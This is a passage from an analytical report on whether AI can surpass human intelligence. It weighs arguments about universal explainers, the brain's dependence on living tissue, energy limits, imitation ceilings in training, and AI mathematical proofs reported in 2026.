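Patel replied that identical twins have very similar IQs even when different families adopt them. Deutsch suggested that some unnoticed feature of identical twins, perhaps in their appearance, might lead adults to treat them alike at a crucial age. That is possible, but he did not identify the feature, and genes that affect the brain are a simpler explanation.

Even if Deutsch is right about what causes the differences, their size makes his argument a poor reason to feel reassured about machines. If the worst reader in the survey and the inventor of quantum computing are both universal explainers, then universal explainers can differ enormously in performance. A machine could be as far beyond the best physicist as that physicist is beyond someone who cannot read, without being more universal than either.

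Chalmers makes a similar point in reply to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that ordinary computers could never lead to superintelligence because they could never create machines of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers answers that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and that nothing suggests any human is near the top of it.

### Truths that might be closed to human minds

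The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if that mind cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. He has argued that human minds may be closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. Rees's speculation about other forms of intelligence is similar.

Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural does not answer McGinn, who thinks that the explanation is natural but out of our reach. Chimpanzees cannot grasp quantum theory, yet it is not supernatural. Deutsch gives a better reply in the interview with Patel, where he says that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. Mathematicians did this when they proved that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can answer them. Even then, he adds, people can understand much about what they cannot compute. If a law of physics contained an undecidable function,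 physicists could still write the law down and study its properties.

Nobody has given a comparable proof that there is anything human minds cannot understand, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since, as one of the forum commenters says, if there is something people cannot think of, they cannot think of it. But Deutsch has no proof of the opposite either, and in his book he calls it a guess that every true AI would be a universal explainer.

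Alanf argues that people who know how to write an AI could also simulate it, so speed and memory would not limit what they could understand. That does not follow, because they could run the simulation without understanding it, just as poodles simulating a genius would not need to understand the genius's ideas.

Cognitive closure would also make the substrate less important. If people cannot form certain concepts because of how their brains are organised, faster hardware with the same organisation would not help, but a brain of living neurons organised differently might.

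### Is there an upper limit?

If intelligence has an upper limit and AI is already close to it, neither better hardware nor better methods would take machines far beyond people. Some tasks do have such a limit. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no mind can correctly predict the toss of a fair coin more than half the time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) accepts that intelligence itself has limits, since even an optimal reasoner could not know or do everything.

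Progress could also level off without reaching perfection. The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued against Chalmers that ever smaller improvements can add up to a limited total. For example, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 points and so on never add up to more than 20. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each step as an improvement of at least some fixed size. That answers the formal objection but leaves open whether real improvements would stay that large.

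There is therefore probably a limit, but it is much harder to show that AI is near it, because nobody knows where it is. Slower progress on one measure is weak evidence that AI is close, because a system can stall at one kind of task while it keeps improving at others. Reaching human level would be a sign of the limit only if people are near it, and the physical constraints on brains give no reason to think they are.

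*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions "optimal intelligence per unit resource" as one form of perfection that a system might approach. A system that reached this limit on efficiency could not use its chips any better, so its owners could improve it only by buying more.

### Words and performance

Some of these disagreements are only about words, such as whether a fast copy of an ordinary person counts as superintelligent. Deutsch's refusal to call AI systems general intelligences is partly about words too. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks nobody can test for general intelligence as they would test software, because people are set apart by choosing their own motivations. A machine could outdo people at every task without meeting that standard.

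In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries that people lack the speed, endurance or calculating power to make. But he thinks this happens only in closed settings, such as games with fixed rules or data that someone has already cleaned. Elsewhere, scientists have to agree on what counts as data and invent new language for problems that nobody foresaw. He says that an AI cannot do this without taking part in their community, so an AI that did it alone would refute his claim.

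Researchers could also test the question about the fast dog with AI systems, by giving a weaker system far more time than a stronger one and seeing whether it catches up. If the weaker system's success rate levels off well below the stronger one's, the difference between them is more than speed.

Deutsch and McGinn disagree about something that would show in performance, but only one result would be decisive. Suppose a machine produces a theory that no physicist understands but whose predictions keep coming true. People could then study it for as long as they liked, with the machine as their teacher. If they came to understand it, that theory at least was never beyond human understanding. If they failed, the disagreement would remain, because Deutsch could always say that they needed more time.

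## Whether human-like thinking needs living tissue

Proponents of digital minds assume that enough chips could do whatever a brain does. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt this because they think a brain's abilities depend on the chemistry of living cells. If they are right, a new substrate could make general intelligence harder to reach, even if it allowed greater speed and size.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, puts the doubt in terms of what people could feasibly build. By her definition, a system's abilities are practically medium independent if they meet two conditions:

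1. There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything that researchers have found the system can do.

An ability that fails either condition is practically medium dependent. "Feasibly" means with resources people can reasonably expect to have. Silicon counts as fundamentally different from living cells.

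An ordinary computer meets both conditions. Engineers could build its circuits from other components, and it would still run the same programs, though perhaps less efficiently. But not every material would work. A mechanical computer like the one Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century could in principle run Microsoft Word, but nobody could build one large and fast enough.

To reproduce human-like thinking on a computer, a description of the brain has to be detailed enough to capture what thinking depends on and simple enough to run. Artificial neural networks run on chips, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and learn at very different rates from animals. A description that included every molecule might leave nothing out, but no computer could run it. The disagreement is about whether a description with an intermediate level of detail could meet both conditions.

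### Why it is cheap to exploit a material

Chirimuuta illustrates her main argument with the example of a forearm. Someone who signals only by holding an arm up or down sends one bit at a time. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, the same arm can send four bits at a time. But the 16-angle code depends on how an elbow bends, so it would not work with a lamp that can only be on or off. The observer will also misread it more often than the up-or-down code.

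Digital computers give up this kind of efficiency. They use only two voltage ranges, and they use extra energy for things like fans to keep heat and other disturbances from affecting the result. In return, they are precise, and their programs can run on any similar machine.

There was no evolutionary pressure to make that trade, since no animal ever needed to move its mind to another body. Neurons take a lot of energy to build and maintain, so an animal that used more of its cells' properties for signalling got more signalling from the same food. *Is the mind a program?*, a forum post, adds that natural selection usually reuses existing processes rather than building a new mechanism as a separate module. Chirimuuta concludes that the brain probably uses so many properties of its material that no simple description could capture all its abilities.

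But brains also have to be reliable. Cells die, proteins wear out and body temperature changes, yet people go on thinking in much the same way. In an earlier review, Chirimuuta herself wrote that biological systems "robustly maintain their functional profiles" despite constant disturbances. That requires many small details to make little difference to what the brain does, and a simpler description could leave such details out. Evolution had to balance economy against reliability, and the resource argument does not show how far it favored either one.

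### Chemical signals

The most concrete evidence that thinking depends on its physical medium is that brains do much of their signalling with chemicals. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) discusses several examples. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads through brain tissue and affects cells without crossing a synapse. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them, so the brain's metabolism can't be cleanly separated from its information processing.

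According to research that Chirimuuta cites, most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions, which use little energy. Neurons use electrical pulses, which take more energy, when a signal has to travel far or arrive at a precise time. Even then, the pulse usually triggers the release of a chemical at a synapse.

Simulating all the chemistry in a neuron is infeasible. Cao notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing, and a neuron contains billions of proteins.

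A useful model of the brain might not need to track each protein, though. If nitric oxide affects neurons through its concentration, a model could store that concentration as one number for each small region of tissue. Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop on brain emulation expected to need roughly this level of detail. A model based only on electrical pulses is probably incomplete because it leaves out chemical signals, but those signals don't show that human-like thinking needs living tissue.

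Neuroscientists still don't know how much detail a model of the brain can leave out. Chirimuuta cites a very simplified model of one layer of the visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about reproducing very specific abilities in other materials, and mainly doubts whether everything a mind does could be reproduced at once.

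### Drayson and Piccinini

Chirimuuta also describes an opposing view from the philosopher Zoe Drayson. Drayson accepts that the properties of neurons affect how a brain processes information. But she argues that to compute is to implement a formal system, which by definition could run on another medium, so computation in neurons is as medium independent as computation in electronics.

Gualtiero Piccinini holds that thinking is computation, and he cites as evidence artificial neural networks that successfully model the visual system. In his view, computing, unlike catching mice, doesn't require parts with particular physical properties. People can make mousetraps from many materials, but the parts need properties such as rigidity because every trap has to act on a physical mouse.

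Chirimuuta replies that people invented digital computers to implement formal systems, whereas brains evolved without any such purpose. A neuroscientist's model is abstract because it leaves things out, which doesn't show that the brain runs the model. She adds that even if the brain does implement a formal system, that is of little use if the alternative hardware would be a data centre "the size of Asia".

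Drayson and Chirimuuta could both be right, since one discusses what computation is and the other what people can build. Piccinini's example is more relevant to the practical question because it concerns networks that already run on chips. These networks reproduce only part of what the visual system does, but without any of its chemistry.

### From energy to numbers

Thagard (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*. He argues that all real information processing depends on energy, and energy depends on a material substrate. Information processing therefore depends on its substrate, which makes substrate independence false.

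Thagard admits that this is not a strict proof, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. Boiling water also depends on a source of energy, for example, but it boils as well on a gas stove as on an electric one. He claims only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases. His more useful point is that a difference in amount can become a difference in kind. An animal with too little food dies, and people will scrap a machine that costs too much to run. We need figures to decide whether a digital mind would be such a machine.

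*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) bases its estimate on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. One of the project's simulations, of 10 million neurons, drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to compute one second of activity. The paper scales up this power use in proportion to the number of neurons, then corrects for the simulation's slow speed.

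| Simulation | Neurons | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a mouse's cortex, 30,000 times slower than life | 10 million | 270 kilowatts |
| Whole mouse brain, equally slow | 100 million | 2.7 megawatts |
| Human brain, equally slow | 100 billion | 2.7 gigawatts |
| Human brain at natural speed | 100 billion | 81 terawatts |

They then estimated the power a superintelligence would need as

*E*<sub>ASI</sub> = *E*<sub>brain</sub> × *f* × *G* × *s*.

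Here *E*<sub>brain</sub> is the power of a human brain, which they put at 12 watts. The factor *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs for the same work, and they set it at 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, about four times what the figures in the table imply. *G* is the number of people the machine has to match, which they took to be all 8 billion. The last term, *s*, is how far the machine has to surpass them, and they set it at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts, or about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. Surpassing a single person by the same margin would take 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

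Nearly all of this depends on *f*, which measures the resources a detailed biological simulation needs. Stiefel and Coggan justify using it by assuming that equal intelligence requires equal computation, however a machine is built. They allow that a less detailed imitation of the brain might need 1,000 times less, but rule out larger reductions from clever programming.

The power required falls much further if a thinking brain needs less detail than they suppose. On the simple estimate given earlier for digital hardware, a few hundred AI chips could hold and run a brain's connections at natural speed. They would draw a few hundred kilowatts, roughly 200 million times less than 81 terawatts. That estimate may well leave out something essential, but the gap shows how much the energy argument depends on the level of detail needed, which is still unknown.

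Stiefel and Coggan do not count success in limited domains, such as mazes or written text, as evidence against their argument. This position was easier to defend in 2023, when AI on ordinary chips could do much less intellectual work than it can now.

### Paying for a brain one does not need

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, had already answered a similar argument by the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who claimed that a digital computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that chips would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts would power about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second on the computers of the time, which is more than most estimates for the brain. Those estimates vary so much that a person can get almost any energy requirement by choosing among them.

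Sandberg's main objection is that an AI does not have to work like a brain. Adding a thousand numbers takes a person about an hour and a computer a few microseconds. At 20 watts, the person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A processor that draws 100 watts for ten microseconds uses a thousandth of a joule, 72 million times less. Each neuron is very efficient, but billions of them are active during each small step of the sum.

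Arithmetic is an extreme example, since brains did not evolve to do it. For tasks such as crossing a crowded room, the comparison may favour the brain. But the arithmetic example shows that a machine can use less energy than a person on the same task. Sandberg treats the brain's energy use only as proof that a system that efficient can exist, and says that others could be far more or less efficient.

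### The minimum energy of computation

Physics does set a minimum for some operations. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

*kT* ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per degree, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, about 310 degrees, this comes to 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. (Sandberg gives a figure less than half as large, apparently by mistake.) A brain's 20 watts could therefore pay for at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second.

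Sandberg reports an estimate of 10<sup>−14</sup> joules for a signal crossing a synapse and 10<sup>−10</sup> joules for a neuron's pulse. These figures fit the brain's total power, since a hundred billion pulses a second would use 10 watts and 10<sup>15</sup> synaptic events a second would use another 10.

| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 1 |
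| One signal crossing a synapse | 10<sup>−14</sup> | 3 million |
| One 8-bit operation on a leading AI chip, very roughly | 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 70 million |
| One 32-bit operation on a graphics chip of the mid-2010s | 4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 13 billion |
| One pulse of a neuron | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 30 billion |

Brains and chips are both far above the minimum, so this law does not prevent chips from becoming as efficient as synapses. But the rows are not directly comparable, because a synapse does more than erase a bit or multiply two numbers.

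Sandberg calculates that if the brain has about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, its 20 watts could power at most roughly 8 million bit erasures per synapse per second. Simulating the electrical behaviour of one synapse in detail takes about 1.2 million arithmetic operations a second. That leaves about seven erasures for each operation, and an ordinary multiplication erases many more. So even a perfect conventional computer, working at body temperature, could not simulate every synapse in this detail on 20 watts.

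This supports Chirimuuta's claim that copying a brain's processes in another material takes a lot of resources. But a data centre can use more power than the brain's 20 watts. A simpler model of a neuron may also be good enough, and it needs only 13 operations where the detailed one needs 1,200.

At the other extreme, in one theoretical model, a network of neurons loses only about one bit of information per pulse. Erasing information at that rate across the whole brain would take at least 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> watts. Sandberg says this is a very weak lower limit, and nobody expects to build a mind that runs on so little. But it is more than 23 powers of ten below the 81 terawatts that Stiefel and Coggan's method gives for one simulated brain. Until researchers know which of the brain's details matter for thinking, energy arguments cannot rule out much.

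### Are chips close to their own limits?

The chip figures in the table leave out the energy and time needed to fetch numbers from memory. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, known for methods that let AI models run on less memory, argues that this overhead will soon stop digital hardware from improving. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes much more efficient, but moving data does not improve as much. For example, a chip's larger memory caches use the same technology as its smallest one but are slower because the data has further to travel.

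Dettmers thinks that graphics chips reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. Each equal gain in AI's ability also takes several times the resources of the one before. Better chips used to offset that growth, and without them he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

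Similarly, he thinks human brains cannot get any larger because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for a bigger one. That may help explain why they stopped evolving to be larger, but it is less convincing as a permanent limit for well-fed people, because extra neurons need so little food.

A week later, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarised a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level software for AI chips. Fu pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that finished models often use less than 10 per cent when answering users. Full use of the same chips would therefore make training about five times faster and answering more than ten times faster. He also noted that the models of the time had been trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of newer chips.

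Fu's reply shows room to improve but does not rule out a limit. Software cannot raise a chip's use above 100 per cent, and much of the unused capacity may be idle because of the memory problem that Dettmers describes.

AI improved a great deal in 2026, which is a bigger problem for Dettmers's argument. By Kaplan's account, better methods have mattered more than extra computing. Dettmers's own research is a small example. Without needing a better chip, he raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate at fixing bugs in a standard programming test from almost zero to 24 per cent. Much of the gain came from correcting small slips, such as misspelt function names.

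His prediction is also partly about robots, because he counts physical work as part of general intelligence. He could be right about household robots but wrong about intellectual work.

### What neuromorphic chips have achieved

Neuromorphic chips borrow some features of the brain to save energy. They typically have many small processors working in parallel, each with its memory close by, and signals pass between them only when an artificial neuron fires. This design reduces the data movement that worries Dettmers.

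Thagard describes TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons that IBM presented in the mid-2010s. He says it could perform 46 billion synaptic operations a second on 70 milliwatts, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> joules each. But the 46 billion seems to be the rate per watt, and if so, each operation took about 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> joules. That is 2,000 times the estimate for a real synapse, which also does more than an artificial one.

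In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a much larger system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses that uses up to 2,600 watts. Matching even a low estimate of the brain's synapse count, 10<sup>14</sup>, would take nearly 800 of these systems. Together they would use about 2 megawatts, or 100,000 times the brain's power. Neuromorphic chips can be very efficient at tasks that suit them, but the leading AI models still run on ordinary digital chips.

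Most neuromorphic chips use conventional silicon and imitate only the brain's electrical pulses. Some researchers are experimenting with organic materials, including membranes with structures like ion channels. According to a review that Chirimuuta quotes, organic devices can run on little power but tend to be slow, unstable and inconsistent. She expects neuromorphic engineering to make computers more efficient, but thinks the only feasible way to achieve human-like general AI is to build with living cells, which is currently out of reach.

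### Kelly and Jaeger

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that different computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory. In his view, a machine's material affects which kinds of thinking it can do well in real time, so very human-like thought would require "very human-like wet tissue". He expected silicon to produce alien minds and considered this their main advantage.

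His prediction that AI would be unlike us has held up fairly well, since AI still combines great ability with odd mistakes. He also thought a general-purpose mind would do many things passably and nothing very well. Today's language models are a strong counterexample, because the same model can write software, discuss history and work on unsolved problems in mathematics.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog reply to Kelly, argues that many of the trade-offs that limit human thinking come from biology. For example, human minds evolved to get along in groups as well as to solve problems. A machine also has trade-offs, but not necessarily the same ones, and it can give up abilities that only an animal needs.

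Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that algorithms cannot have general intelligence because they differ from organisms in three ways. Organisms build and maintain themselves, which gives them their own goals, while people supply an algorithm's goals. Organisms also do not separate hardware from software, since genes encode the enzymes that read them. Finally, organisms live in a "large world" full of vague problems, whereas an algorithm's world contains only well-defined data. He predicts that general AI, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

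Jaeger lists four abilities he thinks algorithms cannot have: common sense, setting their own goals, handling ambiguity and finding new ways to represent knowledge. AI has made obvious progress on some of these, at least in performance. Language models can explain a pun, ask what a vague request means and turn a loose description into a working program. They can also divide a task into smaller goals, although people still usually choose the task. Their mathematical proofs are weaker evidence against him, because he already accepted that algorithms can outperform people on intricate, well-defined problems.

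He could call all of this mimicry, since he thinks algorithms only imitate what living things do. But if nothing a machine does could count as evidence against his claim, the claim is about the nature of machines and doesn't limit what they can achieve. He says living things differ from other matter in how they are organised, and he doesn't claim that their ingredients are special, so in this report's terms his argument is more about architecture than substrate.

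### Copying human thinking and surpassing its results

Cao warns against confusing an answer with the process that produced it. A chess move is the same whether a machine displays it, announces it or moves the piece, but this does not show that the machine found the move as a person would. Cao uses this point against people who assume that thinking must be possible in any material because its answers can take any form.

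The same distinction limits what we can conclude about superintelligence from medium dependence. A proof can be correct, or a medicine effective, whether or not its discoverer had astrocytes. A machine that cannot copy human thinking may still get better results another way. Chirimuuta accepts that digital networks may already have an "alien" form of intelligence, and Thagard accepts that engineers might achieve full AI while ignoring how human minds work.

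Tasks that require reproducing a person's reactions, such as predicting what one particular person will find funny, may be exceptions. A machine could learn a lot from that person's past reactions, but an exact prediction might need details of their brain that a simpler model leaves out. Few intellectual tasks are like this, so a machine could fall short on these and still be far above human level.

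Medium dependence matters much more for human-like AI. If human thinking needs living tissue, brain emulation will not work, and nobody will be able to run thousands of fast copies of the best expert. An artificial mind that thought as people do would have neurons as slow and noisy as ours, and it could not be copied exactly. This would give the inheritance argument a physical reason, which its own premises lack, why a human-like AI would keep some of the main human limits. Such a mind could still have a larger or better organised brain, and these limits would not apply to machines that think in other ways.

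## Whether learning from people keeps a machine at human level

Language models do not grow up as people do, but people wrote most of the text they learn from. A machine could therefore pick up human limits from its data, even if it was free of the limits of human growth and living tissue.

### The case for a ceiling

In pretraining, a language model learns to give every possible next word a probability. In a given context, its average loss is

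*L* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is how often people continue with the word *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when *q* equals *p* for every word. A perfectly trained model would therefore write what people write, as often as they write it, mistakes included.

The same reasoning applies to a model that learns chess from records of human games. In any position, a perfect imitator would choose each move as often as the players in its data do, so on average its moves would be as good as theirs and worse than the best player's. Engineers could label the games with the players' ratings and ask the model for a champion's moves, but it would then play no better than the champion.

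Even that ceiling is quite high, since a machine that equalled the best specialist in every field would surpass any individual. But if the argument is right, the machine would never solve a problem that all the specialists had failed to solve.

### A proof that learning from data is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They argued that machine learning cannot feasibly produce human-like cognition at all. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method and has perfect data, meaning as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, for which

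Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*.

Here *s* is a situation, *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of things a person might do in it, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. The program only has to beat random choice by a small margin, *ε*. The result is more striking because this is a very low standard for human-likeness.

The proof starts from a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be hard. Someone is given inputs labelled 0 or 1 and must tell which of two cases holds: either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, she could run it on these examples and test the program it produced. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, she would know that the first case was true. Her method would then solve a whole class of problems that almost all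 experts believe have no fast solution.

This last belief is a fairly safe assumption. Genewein and colleagues mention proposed refutations, by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude, of a stronger assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If those are right, some hard problems take less time to solve than experts thought, but the weaker assumption behind the theorem could still be true.

The proof also makes a more doubtful assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. Michael Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that this assumption is unjustified. Hirahara's hard examples can follow very contrived patterns, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like them. A method can fail on the worst cases and still work on the ones people care about, as programs do when they find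 the shortest trip through tens of thousands of cities.

Guerzhoy saw two main obstacles to repairing the proof. A repair would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. It would also have to account for the built-in preferences of particular learning systems, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others. Applying the theorem only to some hard part of human behaviour would still require defining that part.

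Even a repaired proof would apply only to behaving as people do, so it would not limit how capable a machine could become. A machine can prove a theorem, for example, without behaving like a mathematician. The proof also would not favour one substrate over another, since a learner made of neurons would face the same difficulty with the same data.

### Averaging out mistakes

A model can play better than the people it learned from if their mistakes differ. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to continue transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They proved that low-temperature sampling, a simple change to how a model chooses its moves, can produce this effect.

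A model normally picks each option with the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that it has learned. At temperature *τ*, it uses

*q<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*τ*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>1/*τ*</sup>

instead. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature close to 0 makes the model nearly always choose the most popular option. The table shows how often it would find the right move in two imaginary positions. In both, 40 per cent of the players in the data find it. In the first position, the other players divide equally between six different mistakes. In the second, they all make the same one.

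| Temperature | Right move, six different mistakes | Right move, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The model acts like a vote among the players in its data. Voting removes mistakes they make independently but strengthens the ones they share, and it cannot find a move that none of them would consider.

Experts share mistakes too. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, and since the 1960s mathematicians have looked for the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often told him with extreme confidence that this power was 2. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's systems proved that it is exactly 9/4. A model that averaged those colleagues'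 opinions would have given the wrong answer with high confidence.

### Combining what different people know

Natalie Abreu, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, called the removal of individual mistakes "skill denoising" and described two other ways a model can surpass its sources. In "skill selection", it follows each expert on the subjects that expert knows best. In "skill generalization", it combines what several experts know to answer a question that none of them could. They studied all three with simulated experts, each of whom knew only part of a network of facts, and found that diverse data helped.

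Combining knowledge matters more as knowledge becomes more specialised. A subject with 1,000 specialities has 499,500 pairs of them and about 166 million groups of three. People who know one or two specialities well can explore only a tiny fraction of these combinations, whereas a language model's training data includes something about nearly all the specialities.

Two of the AI proofs described below seem to have benefited from such breadth. Guy Blanc and three colleagues studied one of them, a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers, and wrote that it draws on several lines of work in two areas of mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument in the other proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

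Large groups of people can also pool their knowledge, though much more slowly. A machine that only combined what people know would therefore surpass any individual, but perhaps not a very well-coordinated team.

### Why prediction can be harder than imitation

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose that someone chooses two prime numbers, multiplies them, and writes

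829,348,951 = 7,919 × 104,729.

The writer only had to do one multiplication, but a reader who sees the left-hand side and has to predict the right must find the factors, which would take 1,000 divisions if they tried each prime in turn. Scientific papers pose a similar problem, since the authors may have spent a year on an experiment before writing down the result. A model that could predict the result from the description of the method would know more about the subject than the authors did when they started.

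Reaching the lowest possible loss can therefore require more ability than the person who wrote the text had. But a model may not acquire an ability just because its training target rewards it. If the numbers had hundreds of digits, the model would probably just learn to guess. A model also may not use all the ability it has. One that predicts weak chess players perfectly will play weak chess when asked to continue their games, even if it needed a deep understanding of chess to predict them so well.

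### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning departs furthest from imitation because it makes any behaviour that scores well more likely, whether or not a person would behave that way. Whatever scores the model's attempts does not have to be able to solve the task. A proof checker, for example, can verify a proof that no person has thought of.

In practice, engineers often start from a model that imitates people and penalise it for moving too far from that starting point. In theory, the best compromise is

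*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) *e*<sup>*r*(*x*)/*β*</sup>,

where *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of making attempt *x*, *r*(*x*) is 1 if the attempt passes the check and 0 if it fails, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the original model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. With *β* = 0.2, training would raise its success rate to about 13 per cent, and with *β* = 0.1 to about 96 per cent. An attempt that the original model would never make stays at zero, so training needs some successes to build on. Engineers can often provide them by starting with easier tasks.

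AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, was early proof that a machine can go far beyond human ability without learning from human games. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). It began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, with the rules determining who had won. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

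Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

The result of a Go game is unusually easy to check, and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Today's language models get their general knowledge from human text and then practise on tasks in mathematics and programming. Genewein and colleagues think that data from a system's own attempts, in simulations and in the real world, might also make up for a shortage of high-quality human text. If so, the share of training data that comes from people could keep falling.

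### Mathematics in autumn 2026

The clearest evidence that machines have surpassed the people they learned from comes from mathematics, where a proof either works or does not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 370 results. One of them, described in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to find. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. According to Torres, most of the October results came from a single prompt.

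In her first reactions to the proof, Moshkovitz said the system had invented a "completely new bizarre code" by a strange recursive construction, which does not suggest a copy of human work. The system had solved a problem that specialists could not, but it explained the solution worse than most students would. Moshkovitz complained that the paper was horribly written, that its citations were often irrelevant, and that nobody could read it without an AI's help.

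In November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in the late 2000s. The conjecture is about polynomials, but it implies that on nearly all random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. The proof builds on ideas from earlier mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer.

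In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that some specialists and graduate students had built their whole research programmes around the conjecture. He thinks people would very likely have proved it given some more years, so in his view the machine was much faster than the specialists but did nothing beyond their ability. The result on matrix multiplication surprised him more, because he had not expected proving any power above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

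Two weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, the best-known problem in mathematics, puts the tightest possible limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had worked on it for more than 150 years. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

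The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis and that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

The machine's share of the credit is harder to determine. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages of Alpöge's letter in which he says that he chose the direction, had Claude combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided it to the right version of the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

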